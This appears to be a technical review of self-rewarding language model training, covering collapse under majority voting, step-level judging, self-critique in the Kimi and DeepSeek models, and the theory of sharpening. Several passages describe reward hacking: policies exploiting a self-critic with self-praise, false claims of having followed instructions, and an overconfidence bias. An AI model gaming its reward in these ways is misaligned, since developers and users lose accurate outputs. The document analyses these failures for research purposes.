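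*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the effect of dataset size to changes that different problems have in common. Each problem pushes the model towards its own majority answer, but part of that push is the same for all problems and adds up as their number grows. The model did not collapse when the researchers removed this shared part, but did when they put it back. They also found that sharpening can generalise from one problem to another, which under some conditions stops additional data from causing collapse.

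A rising test score early in training is not good evidence that the labels are correct. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong at the start. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, yet the model's accuracy on AIME and AMC problems had improved. The researchers think training made the model more decisive in general, which helped on other problems where its usual answer was right. They also cite earlier work for another possibility, that early training mostly teaches the model to present answers in the required format.

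### Judging single steps

A vote counts only final answers, so it can reward a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the policy judge each step of a solution instead. They used the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math.

The method relies heavily on outside help at the start. OpenAI's o1 divided 28,889 existing solutions into numbered steps, and the policy learned to imitate them. To create the judging examples, the group trained a separate 72B model to score steps, using PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on individual steps. This scorer selected pairs of better and worse steps, and o1 wrote a comparison of each pair. The group kept the comparisons in which o1 agreed with the scorer and gave the same verdict whichever step came first. That left 4,679 examples, 500 of which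 the group set aside for testing.

In each round of self-labelling, the policy solves new problems one step at a time:

1. It writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares each candidate with the others and counts the wins.
3. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step.
4. The solution continues from the chosen step. If all six candidates tie, the policy goes back one step.

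DPO then trains the policy on these pairs of steps, given the problem and the steps before them. The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding, which grades whole solutions. The figures are average percent accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| | After the starting data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, judging steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
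| 7B, grading whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 72B, judging steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| 72B, grading whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |

Self-labelling by steps added 4.4 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. The starting data, which relied on outside help, had already added 15.2 and 7.3 points, so it accounted for most of the improvement over the original models.

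The averages also give a lot of weight to two very small tests. AIME has 30 problems and AMC has 40, but each counts as much as MATH, which has 5,000. These two tests account for about 60% of the 7B model's average gain (six additional correct answers) and 80% of the 72B model's (eight). Chance could explain the 72B model's improvement on MATH, from 75.6% to 76.6%, but not the 7B model's, from 69.5% to 73.3%.

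The judge didn't improve. On the 500 test examples, the 7B model agreed with the verdicts of o1 and the scorer 92.8% of the time before self-labelling and 92.2% after three rounds. The 72B model agreed 95.6% of the time both before and after. The changes in the rounds between are no larger than sampling error, though Zhang and colleagues interpret them as a meaningful dip and recovery. The labels were accurate from the start and stayed accurate, at least on steps like those in the test.

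The models' solutions did change in structure. On MATH, the 72B model went from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5, while the average step became 58% longer. Total length barely changed, so this isn't the length exploitation seen in chat models, although the group suspects that the judge's preferences contributed to the change.

Comparing steps may be easier than grading whole solutions. In one test, GPT-4o's step comparisons agreed with human verdicts 88% of the time, while its whole-solution scores agreed 32% of the time. However, a comparison has fewer possible outcomes than a score, so some of that difference is due to chance agreement. Three short rounds are also too few to show whether judging steps would prevent the collapse seen in longer runs.

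### Starting accuracy, difficulty and when to stop

A model benefits from its own labels if its most likely answers are already right. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's most likely answer was correct. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and replaced one right answer with a wrong one.

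Models also differ in how long they can train on their own labels before failing. With majority voting on DAPO, Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 steps, while the rewards for a 1.5B Qwen model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers. He et al. therefore propose the number of steps before collapse as a low-compute way to choose a model for training. They state that this requires no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which can't be measured without an answer key.

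Difficulty matters for the same reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, they saw no collapse in three passes, and accuracy came close to that from training on the whole dataset with true answers. They could select the easy problems without an answer key by taking those with the largest majorities among the model's answers. The self-assigned reward soon settled at around 0.9, so the model had little left to learn from these problems. They warn that collapse could still occur with longer training.

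Stopping training in time also works, but it needs outside labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that about 170 DAPO problems with true answers were enough to identify a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. They also tried computing the labels once from the starting model and never updating them. Training stayed stable, and the model performed about as well as with updated labels. The frozen judge that Zhu and colleagues tested had a similar effect on stability.

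A more promising exception is a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and had each model judge whether its own expression was correct. The accuracy of these verdicts dropped at around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. He et al. class this as an external reward, but the verdicts come from the model, so the reward still depends on the model's ability to check answers. The instruction-trained 1.7B model succeeded with both checking prompts, but the base version succeeded with only one.

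### Answers without a key

Majority voting can't label essays or advice directly, since two long answers almost never match. Written grades and implicit rewards replace it there, and He and colleagues leave such methods out of their analysis. The exact form of collapse probably doesn't carry over to these tasks, because a policy that answered "1" to every request would get full marks for agreement but very low marks for relevance. Most preference schemes also keep their labels fixed within a round and stop after two to four rounds, which makes them more like Shafayat and colleagues' stable run than the one that collapsed.

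The underlying weakness does carry over, because a model's labels can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. In SPA's third round, the raw win rate rose while the length-controlled win rate fell. This resembles the split between reward and accuracy in mathematics, though on a much smaller scale.

The safeguards are harder to transfer to tasks without an answer key. Developers then need human ratings or a different model's judgments to decide when to stop training, and these can share the labeller's biases. A gradual shift towards fluent but less accurate advice would also be much harder to spot than a model answering "1" to every problem.

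## Self-judging in the training of released models

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, trained to test a method. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, have also had much larger models judge their own answers while training them for release. Both use self-judging mainly for tasks without an answer key and combine it with rewards from other sources.

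### How Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Part of its reinforcement learning used tasks whose results a program can check. The launch post on the Kimi website gives mathematics and competition programming as examples, and writing a research report as a counterexample. K2 judged its own answers on subjective tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended questions.

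Moonshot calls the two roles the actor and the critic. K2 first learned to act as a critic during instruction training, from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. Reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

1. The actor writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The critic compares them in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
3. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
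4. The critic also keeps training, on the actor's answers to problems with checkable results.

Step 3 doesn't use DPO, but the mathematics is closely related. For K answers to a prompt, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right]^2$$

Here r̄ is the average reward of the K answers, π_old is the policy that generated them, and τ limits how far the new policy moves. Each square is zero when the log-ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ. Suppose τ is 2 and the average reward is 0.4. An answer with a reward of 1 has a target log-ratio of 0.3, which would make it about 35% more likely than under π_old. An answer with a reward of 0 has a target of −0.2, which would make it about 18% less likely.

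DPO uses the same relation in reverse to compute a reward from a change in probability. In Moonshot's loss, the average reward r̄ replaces the term containing Z(x). Unlike DPO's loss, this one depends on how far apart the rewards are, but Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns the critic's ranking into numerical rewards.

Step 4 is the main difference from the earlier loops, because K2's critic learns from results that it doesn't decide. Yuan and colleagues didn't train their judge directly once the first stage was over, and the judge in meta-rewarding learned from the model's own verdicts. Moonshot doesn't describe the critic's training examples, but the actor could plausibly solve a problem eight times, and the critic could be rewarded for ranking the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.

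Moonshot argues that this practice also improves the critic's judgment on subjective tasks, but it doesn't report the critic's accuracy. Judging skill doesn't always transfer between subjects. The yes/no judge that Razin and colleagues trained on chat data did no better than chance on RewardBench mathematics, although that model was much smaller and the transfer was in the opposite direction.

Training a critic on checkable problems can correct only the biases that affect its judgments of those problems. The critic will lose reward for favouring long solutions whenever the longer solution is wrong, but a bias towards flattery may never be corrected, because flattery rarely appears in solutions to mathematics problems.

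### The rubrics and their side effect

People at Moonshot wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction, and the company also published two general sets. The first contains three core rubrics:

- clarity and relevance, which favours succinct answers that address what the user wants;
- conversational fluency and engagement, which covers coherence, tone and useful follow-up questions;
- objective and grounded interaction, which penalises flattery and commentary on the conversation itself.

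The second set has two rules meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer may not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it may not explain why it is a good answer. Without the second rule, an answer about stale bread could end by claiming to have clearly covered every cause. The critic might prefer that answer even though the claim doesn't help the reader. The policy could still learn other ways to exploit the critic.

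The critic must apply some rubrics but may weigh the rest against its own preferences. The labels therefore partly reflect the model's own standards, even where people wrote the criteria.

K2's rubrics discourage padding more directly than the one Yuan and colleagues used, which awarded a point for comprehensiveness. K2's clarity rubric discourages unnecessary detail and long lists. Moonshot also set a token budget for each type of task, and cut off and penalised any answer that exceeded it. This limit applies even if the critic prefers a longer answer.

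Moonshot acknowledges that, as a side effect, the critic may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. It attributes this to rules against disclaimers and hedging, and to the clarity rubric's preference for a single definite recommendation. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. The two published prohibitions don't mention hedging, so Moonshot may have used additional rules or applied the published ones more broadly than their wording suggests.

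K2 answered 31% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a difficult test of short factual answers, so many of its factual answers warrant uncertainty. Training the critic on checkable problems may not reduce the bias towards confidence, because a correct final answer receives full credit whether or not the solution expresses doubt.

None of the three core rubrics covers whether an answer is true. Moonshot partly addresses this with a separate model trained to find factual claims that the supplied context doesn't support, and uses its verdicts as another reward. Moonshot also checks for answers that falsely claim to have followed a requirement in the instructions. K2's training therefore relies on outside judges for some of the errors that self-judging is likely to miss.

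As of 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 user votes. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, it led the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 by about 26 points on creative writing (85.0% against 59.3%) and by 15 on hard prompts (54.5% against 39.9%). The lead was larger on creative writing, the kind of task where K2 judged its own outputs during training. But the two models also differ in size, data and the rest of their training, and Moonshot published no comparison of K2 with and without the critic.

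### DeepSeek-V3's votes

DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3's own judgments to help train the model, which it released in December 2024. For questions without a checkable answer, it had V3 evaluate responses several times and used the majority verdict as feedback. The company describes this as a form of Constitutional AI, with written principles guiding the judgments, but it didn't publish the principles.

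These votes count verdicts, whereas those in the section on mathematics counted answers. On RewardBench, V3's accuracy was 87.0% with one verdict per pair and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. The largest gain was on reasoning, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%. As in mathematics, voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. RewardBench uses answers by other models, so these figures don't directly measure how accurately V3 judged its own answers.

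V3's training also included a reward model, which scored creative writing and other open-ended answers. DeepSeek built it from copies of V3 saved after instruction training, using preference data that included the reasoning behind each score. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it divided the scoring between this model and V3's votes, or whether it used the votes directly as rewards for the policy or first trained a reward model on them, as Anthropic did in its original version of Constitutional AI.

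DeepSeek says that the votes significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, but gives no figure. V3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 70.0%, up from 50.5% for DeepSeek-V2.5, but V3 was also much larger and trained on more data. DeepSeek did measure the effect of another part of V3's training, imitating solutions from its reasoning model R1. It trained V2.5 with and without those solutions. With them, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the model's average solution became almost twice as long. A similar test of the votes would have shown both their benefit and any effect on length.

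### What changed in the 2026 models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping separate models that output a score. Rules and test cases still provide the rewards for tasks that are easy to check. For harder tasks, the model being trained also acts as a *generative reward model*, a model whose judgments serve as rewards. It judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering.

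V4's judge is therefore the live policy, and its standards can change at every step of training. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, letting the judge change caused most of the damage once enough labels were wrong. DeepSeek guards against this with a small, varied set of human annotations, which it argues is enough because the model can apply its reasoning ability to judging. It calls the resulting scores highly robust but gives no figures with that claim, and doesn't specify what the judge has to match to be rewarded.

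DeepSeek also does not say who writes the rubrics, which matters when a model grades itself. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which describes a research prototype, warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria could write trivial ones.

The released V4 model is one step removed from this self-judging. DeepSeek first trained specialists in different domains, then combined more than ten of them into one model through *on-policy distillation*. The final model writes answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialists. For specialists E₁ to E_N with weights w_i, it minimises

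$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

This loss contains no grades, so the final model's grading errors can't affect its training at this stage. But the final model can pick up any bias that the specialists learned from grading themselves. If a specialist rewarded itself for long answers, the final model will learn to write long answers by imitating it.

According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot has extended its approach and now uses generative reward models for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts, as well as for chat. The reward models' grades add to the rewards from checkable results and cover qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. To make reward hacking harder, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks, so the policy can't succeed by exploiting the weaknesses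 of just one.

Moonshot presents these graders as a development of K2's self-critique, but its description doesn't make clear whether K2.5 grades itself. At least one judge was an earlier model, since K2 checked K2.5's answers to some visual puzzles. An earlier model's standards stay fixed while the new model trains, but the two may share biases because K2.5 was built from a K2 checkpoint. Moonshot has since released a larger successor with 2.8 trillion parameters, introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026).

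The table compares the main disclosures about the four models.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V4 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Unpublished principles | General rubrics, plus rubrics by Moonshot's data team | Several rubrics per context, author not specified | Rubrics, author not specified |
| Judge | V3, version not specified | K2 as critic, updated during training | Generative reward models, relation to the policy not specified | The live policy |
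| Outside signal | Not specified for the votes | Preference data at the start, then checkable results | Checkable results alongside the grades | A small set of human annotations |
| Separate effect of self-judging | Described as significant, without a figure | No comparison published | No figure with the description | Described as superior, without a figure |

### What the developers' accounts can establish

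These accounts are good evidence that self-judging has moved from research into the training of large released models. They also show that developers combine it with other rewards. They cover only two companies, which is too few to show how common the practice is.

The accounts provide much weaker evidence about how well self-judging works. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways, so a higher benchmark score can't be attributed to any one of them without an ablation, a second training run with only that part removed. Developers also choose what to publish about their own products, and they have little reason to publish a comparison in which an advertised method made no difference.

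Both companies have kept using model judges and expanded their role, which suggests that they found the method worthwhile. Their published results don't show whether they did so because it produced better models or because it cost less than human labels and did no obvious harm.

The cost of a second run probably isn't the only reason for the missing ablations. DeepSeek tested V3's method for balancing work across parts of the network on models with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters instead of repeating the full 671-billion-parameter run. In the K2.5 report, Moonshot tested a technique for shortening answers and found that it cut output by 25–30% with little loss of accuracy.

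A small-scale test of self-judging would be harder to interpret, because label quality depends on the model's strength. The rubric judge that Zhou and colleagues built from Mistral 7B got about half of RewardBench's pairs right, while V3 got 87% right with a single verdict. A method that fails with the first judge might work with the second, so small models' failures in earlier experiments don't show that self-judging fails in models as large as K2 or V4.

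## What self-labelling can add in theory

A label that a model computes from its own probabilities contains no information the model didn't already have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) puts this in terms of the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks. Yet training on such labels has raised accuracy on tests with answer keys, so it must change how the model uses the information it already has.

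The next three subsections use the DPO formulas to calculate what kinds of change are possible. These calculations are idealised because they assume that training covers every possible answer to a prompt and finds the exact minimum of the loss, neither of which real training does.

### Labels drawn at the policy's own odds

Take a policy that has had DPO training on the seed labels, and keep its reference model fixed. For two answers to a prompt, let g₀ be the implicit reward of one minus that of the other. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the first answer a probability q = σ(g₀) of being better. Suppose each label is a random draw with that probability. If training changes the gap to g, the average loss and its slope are

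$$L(g) = -q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = \sigma(g) - q$$

The loss is at its minimum at g = g₀, the policy's starting gap, so the slope there is zero. This holds for every pair at once, so the policy does not change.

In the example about stale bread, the implicit reward was 0.8 higher for the longer answer, which corresponds to a 69% probability of preferring it. Of 100 labels drawn at random with that probability, about 69 would favour the longer answer, and each would push the gap up with a weight of 0.31. The other 31 would each push it down with a weight of 0.69. Each group's weights total about 21.4, so the two effects cancel.

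DICE and SPA always mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen instead of drawing the label at random, so q is 1. The slope of the loss is then σ(g) − 1, which is negative at every gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. As the gap grows without limit, the loss approaches zero, which is consistent with CREAM's convergence theorem. If training covered every pair of answers, the policy would eventually put all its probability on the answer with the highest implicit reward.

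With a fixed reference, the policy moves because the labelling rule rounds 69% up to 100%, and how far it moves depends on when the developers stop training.

### Moving the reference model

DICE and SPA also replace the reference model each round, so every gap in the loss starts at zero. Random labels now do move the policy. The minimum is still at g₀, because the score compares the policy with an older model, but training starts from zero and has to widen the gap by g₀. That is exactly what training on the seed labels did, so the round repeats the seed step. With DICE's baselines, the policy after t rounds is

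$$\pi_t(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{-1}(y|x)\left[\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_{-1}(y|x)}\right]^{t+1}$$

Suppose the original model gave a good and a bad answer equal probability, and training on the seed labels shifted the odds to 2:1 in favour of the good one. One round of self-labelling makes the odds 4:1, and a second makes them 8:1. If the seed labels instead shifted the odds on another prompt to 1.5:1 in favour of the bad answer, the same two rounds make them 2.25:1 and then 3.4:1.

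Weakening the original KL penalty would have the same effect. If r is the reward that seed training fitted, π₀ is proportional to π₋₁·exp(r/β). Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\pi_t(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{-1}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(t+1)\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

After t rounds of self-labelling, the policy is the best one for the same reward with a penalty of β/(t+1). Two rounds at β = 0.1 therefore lead to the policy that seed training would have reached at β = 0.033.

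That can be an improvement if the original penalty was too strong. Suppose the original model preferred a bad answer by 3:1, and training on the seed labels reduced this only to 1.5:1. Another step of the same size makes the good answer more likely, by 1.33:1. Self-labelling can therefore correct a policy's usual answer if the seed labels had already moved the policy in the right direction.

Mistakes grow by the same rule. The table gives the share of good answers on the two prompts that started with even odds.

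| | After seed labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed step in the right direction | 66.7% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| Seed step in the wrong direction | 40.0% | 30.8% | 22.9% | 16.5% | 11.6% |
| Average | 53.3% | 55.4% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 54.3% |

The average peaks in round 2 and then falls towards 50%, because results on one prompt have little room to improve while results on the other keep getting worse. This happens even though the labeller's standard never changes, so a decline after a few rounds doesn't by itself prove drift. The timing depends on the invented odds, so the resemblance to DICE's third-round losses may be a coincidence.

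SPA scores answers against π₋₁ in every round, so each step is larger than the last. Each round squares the odds, so odds of 2:1 would become 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1.

Three features of the real schemes break the pattern:

- **Hard labels** discard the size of each preference. In the calculation, a preference of 1.5:1 moves the policy less than one of 2:1. A hard label gives both the same initial push, so weak preferences, which are probably wrong more often, gain influence. DICE limits this by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers. Hard labels also stop the first round from being an exact copy of the seed step, so the second round's scores measure something slightly different.
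- **A length penalty** adds outside information. In round 1 it multiplies each answer's new probability by exp(−α|y|/β), before rescaling. The outside information is the target that the developers chose for α.
- **Replay** brings back outside labels. Take the prompt where the odds were wrong by 1.5:1, with β = 1. The policy's own random labels would favour the good answer 40% of the time. If the original labels favoured it by 2:1 and made up half the mixture, it would get 53% of the labels, and the wrong odds would shrink to 1.3:1 instead of growing to 2.25:1. In practice the replayed pairs contain other models' answers, so the correction has to generalise to the policy's own.

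### Rewarding whatever is already likely

Much of the published theory uses a simpler reward, the log-probability of an answer under the current policy. Unlike the implicit reward, it involves no reference model. Putting log π into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi(y|x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the policy gives the correct answer 40% and a single wrong answer 60%, the correct one falls to 30.8%, 16.5% and 3.8% over three rounds. If the 60% is instead split evenly among six wrong answers, the correct one rises to 72.7% and then 97.7%. Majority voting depends on how the errors are spread in the same way.

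This reward can't reverse the order of two answers, because raising probabilities to a power preserves their order. Unlike the implicit reward in the 3:1 example, it therefore can't correct a policy's usual answer. SPA's labels also worked less well when they were based on probability alone.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model towards answers it already scores highly. They argue that sharpening can help because a model's best answer may be hard to generate. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance.

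Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss a model's most probable answer. For example, a model might begin with "A" 60% of the time and then pick one of ten equally likely continuations, and begin with "B" 40% of the time and always continue in the same way. The most probable complete answer starts with "B" (40%, against 6% for any answer starting with "A"), but greedy decoding will start with "A". Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer once that answer has more than half the probability, so sharpening past that point makes that answer easy to produce.

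The paper's main method samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. The number of samples needed depends on *coverage*, which the paper measures by averaging 1/π(y*|x) over prompts, where y* is the model's most probable answer. If y* has a probability of 5% for every prompt, the average is 20, and 50 samples will include y* about 92% of the time. The paper proves that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to this average, and that in the worst case no method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities can avoid this growth.

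The requirement is much harder to meet for long answers. If the most probable answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 38,000. The paper also gives a looser definition, which accepts any answer close enough to the most probable one and needs much less coverage.

The proof for a version based on DPO also assumes that the most probable answer is more probable than the second by a fixed factor, and that the network can represent the ideal sharpened policy. This version replaces the usual DPO loss with a squared error that fits the exact difference in log-probability between two answers, so it keeps the margins that are lost with hard labels. Deliberately exploring unlikely answers can remove the dependence on coverage, but the clearest proof of this is for a simple linear model.

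It is a separate assumption that the most probable answer is a good one. Huang and colleagues tested this on mathematics, logic and multiple-choice science. For each combination of model and task they examined, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Picking the most probable of 50 answers beat ordinary sampling in every case and greedy decoding in many. But when the model was weak, taking more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. It also lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, because the most probable answers were short ones that left out the reasoning.

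The 50 samples nearly always included at least one correct answer, which the paper treats as a sign of good coverage. But the main theorem requires the samples to include the single most probable text, and a correct answer doesn't show that they did, because many different texts can end in the same number.

The group then trained models by imitation on four combinations of model and task where picking the most probable answer had looked especially promising. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on the logic test ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K compared with the original model's greedy answers, and Mistral 7B's rose by 8.9% on MATH, with a margin of 5.6. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run. The paper reports no training experiment with the DPO version, so its results support sharpening on selected reasoning tasks but don't test the preference training that most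 self-labelling schemes use.

### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this analysis to repeated rounds. The reward in each round is the log-probability under the current policy, and the loss is the same squared error. Their main theorem limits how often the final policy fails:

$$\Pr_x\!\big[\pi_T(y_T^*|x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{u+v_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad u=c^{-1/2}, \quad v_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

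Here T is the number of rounds, n is the number of pairs per round, y*_T is the final policy's most probable answer, and κ₀ is the starting model's coverage value. The constant c is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

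The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the policy assigns too little probability to its own top answer. The formula does not refer to correct answers or human preferences. A policy whose probability of giving the correct answer falls from 40% to 3.8%, while its probability of giving the wrong one rises from 60% to 96.2%, therefore counts as a success under the theorem.

Fu and colleagues emphasise that v_T, the starting model's influence, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and they conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. But their definition of c includes the starting model, so 1/c is at least 1/π₀ for the top answer on any prompt. It is therefore also at least κ₀, which is an average of those values, so 1/√c is at least √κ₀. The sum u + v_T is at most 2/√c after one round and at least 1/√c after any number of rounds, so additional rounds can at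 most halve the bound.

The formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the starting model's influence has the same problem. It is proportional to log(cκ₀), which is never positive. The bound may well be valid, but it doesn't show that repeated self-labelling makes up for a poor starting model.

They also prove a limit on what a single update can achieve. There are hard cases in which any method that trains on n samples fails on a share of prompts of at least roughly

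$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies the method can choose from. Failure here means that the updated policy gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over 10,000 answers and trains on about 10,000 samples, the limit stays well above zero.

This definition suits problems with one short answer much better than chat. A chat model that can word the same good advice in hundreds of ways will rarely give any one wording half the probability, so it would fail to meet the definition on nearly every prompt even though its advice is good.

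The theorem for repeated rounds also requires β to be at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. Ignoring constants, β could be at most 0.01 with 10,000 pairs, so the exponent 1 + 1/β would be at least 101. A correct answer that started with 40% probability against a single rival would fall to almost zero in one round.

The paper contains no experiments. Fu and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including Yuan and colleagues', found large early gains followed by a plateau, as exponential decay would predict. But many other processes also level off, and those gains were in win rates or accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't predict the third-round losses in DICE and SPA. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for linear models doesn't extend to full transformers, the networks behind current language models.

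### The gap between solving and verifying

Another explanation is that models are better at recognising good answers than at writing them. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) use this idea to describe a whole training run. They represent the *solver* by one sampled answer per prompt. For the *verifier*, they sample several answers, discard those that the model itself grades low, and keep the one with the highest average log-probability per token. They then train the model to imitate the kept answers.

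They define each role's uncertainty as the average negative log-probability of its answers, and treat lower uncertainty as greater capability. If U_s is the solver's uncertainty and U_v the verifier's, the gap is G = U_s − U_v. They assume that it drives both down:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a_s k\,(G-G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -a_v k\,(G-G_\infty)$$

The solver improves faster than the verifier (a_s is larger than a_v), so the gap shrinks exponentially towards a limit G_∞ and both curves level off.

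A larger initial gap between solver and verifier leaves more room for improvement. In an invented example where lower numbers are better, the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 70, and the solver improves three times as fast until the gap closes. The solver falls by 45 and the verifier by 15, so they meet at 55. If the verifier had started at 80, they would have met at 70.

Sun and colleagues chose these equations to describe the overall pattern, rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. Exponential curves fitted ten rounds of training on Phi-4-mini well, with R² above 0.9. That is fairly weak support for the equations, because an exponential with an adjustable start, end and speed will fit almost any smooth curve that levels off.

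The verifier did better than the solver in the experiments, as assumed in the model. Its lower uncertainty was almost guaranteed, though, because the method selects the verifier's answer for low uncertainty. Accuracy is a better test, and the verifier was usually more accurate too.

The solver's accuracy also rose. Phi-4-mini went from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, and Llama 3.2 3B went from 36.0% to 49.2% on MATH and from 63.1% to 88.7% on GSM8K. These gains are on the same problems used for training, so they don't show how much would carry over to new ones.

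The group also replaced some of the verifier's choices with answers from DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this added 1.2 and 3.4 points for the two models on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was clearly stronger. On GSM8K, where the small models had nearly caught up with it, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points. Whether the outside answers arrived early, late or evenly through the run made little difference, as the theoretical model predicts.

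In a separate test on 1-billion-parameter models, the gap was largest in a model without specialised mathematics training and had almost closed in one already trained with reinforcement learning. If larger models behave the same way, a finished model has less to gain from its own labels than an early checkpoint does.

The equations cannot represent a collapse, because uncertainty can only fall towards its limit and the framework counts that fall as improvement. In the longer runs by Shafayat and colleagues and by He and colleagues, models became more certain while their accuracy fell. The framework therefore describes at best the early part of self-training, while low uncertainty still correlates with accuracy.

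### Coherence between answers

All the scores so far treat each prompt separately. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, look instead for a set of answers to many questions that are predictable from one another. For answers a₁ to a_m, they define *coherence* as

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\log_2 p\big(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}\big)$$

where p is the probability the model gives an answer after seeing the earlier questions and answers.

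In their example, a model thinks that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It also thinks that 35% put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, but that only 17.5% do both. If the model answers each question separately, it chooses mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, but if it answers them together, it chooses mayonnaise for both because that combination is more probable. A model can therefore revise an answer without new information by checking it against its other beliefs.

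Searching every combination of answers is impossible, so the method uses an existing technique called Gibbs sampling. It starts with some answer to each question, then repeatedly picks a question at random and resamples its answer with all the other current answers in the prompt.

The paper's main theorem concerns learning from a small labelled set and many unlabelled questions. In this setting, penalising incoherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of its kind when the model behind p is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. They warn that the method with the best guarantee isn't necessarily the best in practice, and they haven't compared theirs with alternatives.

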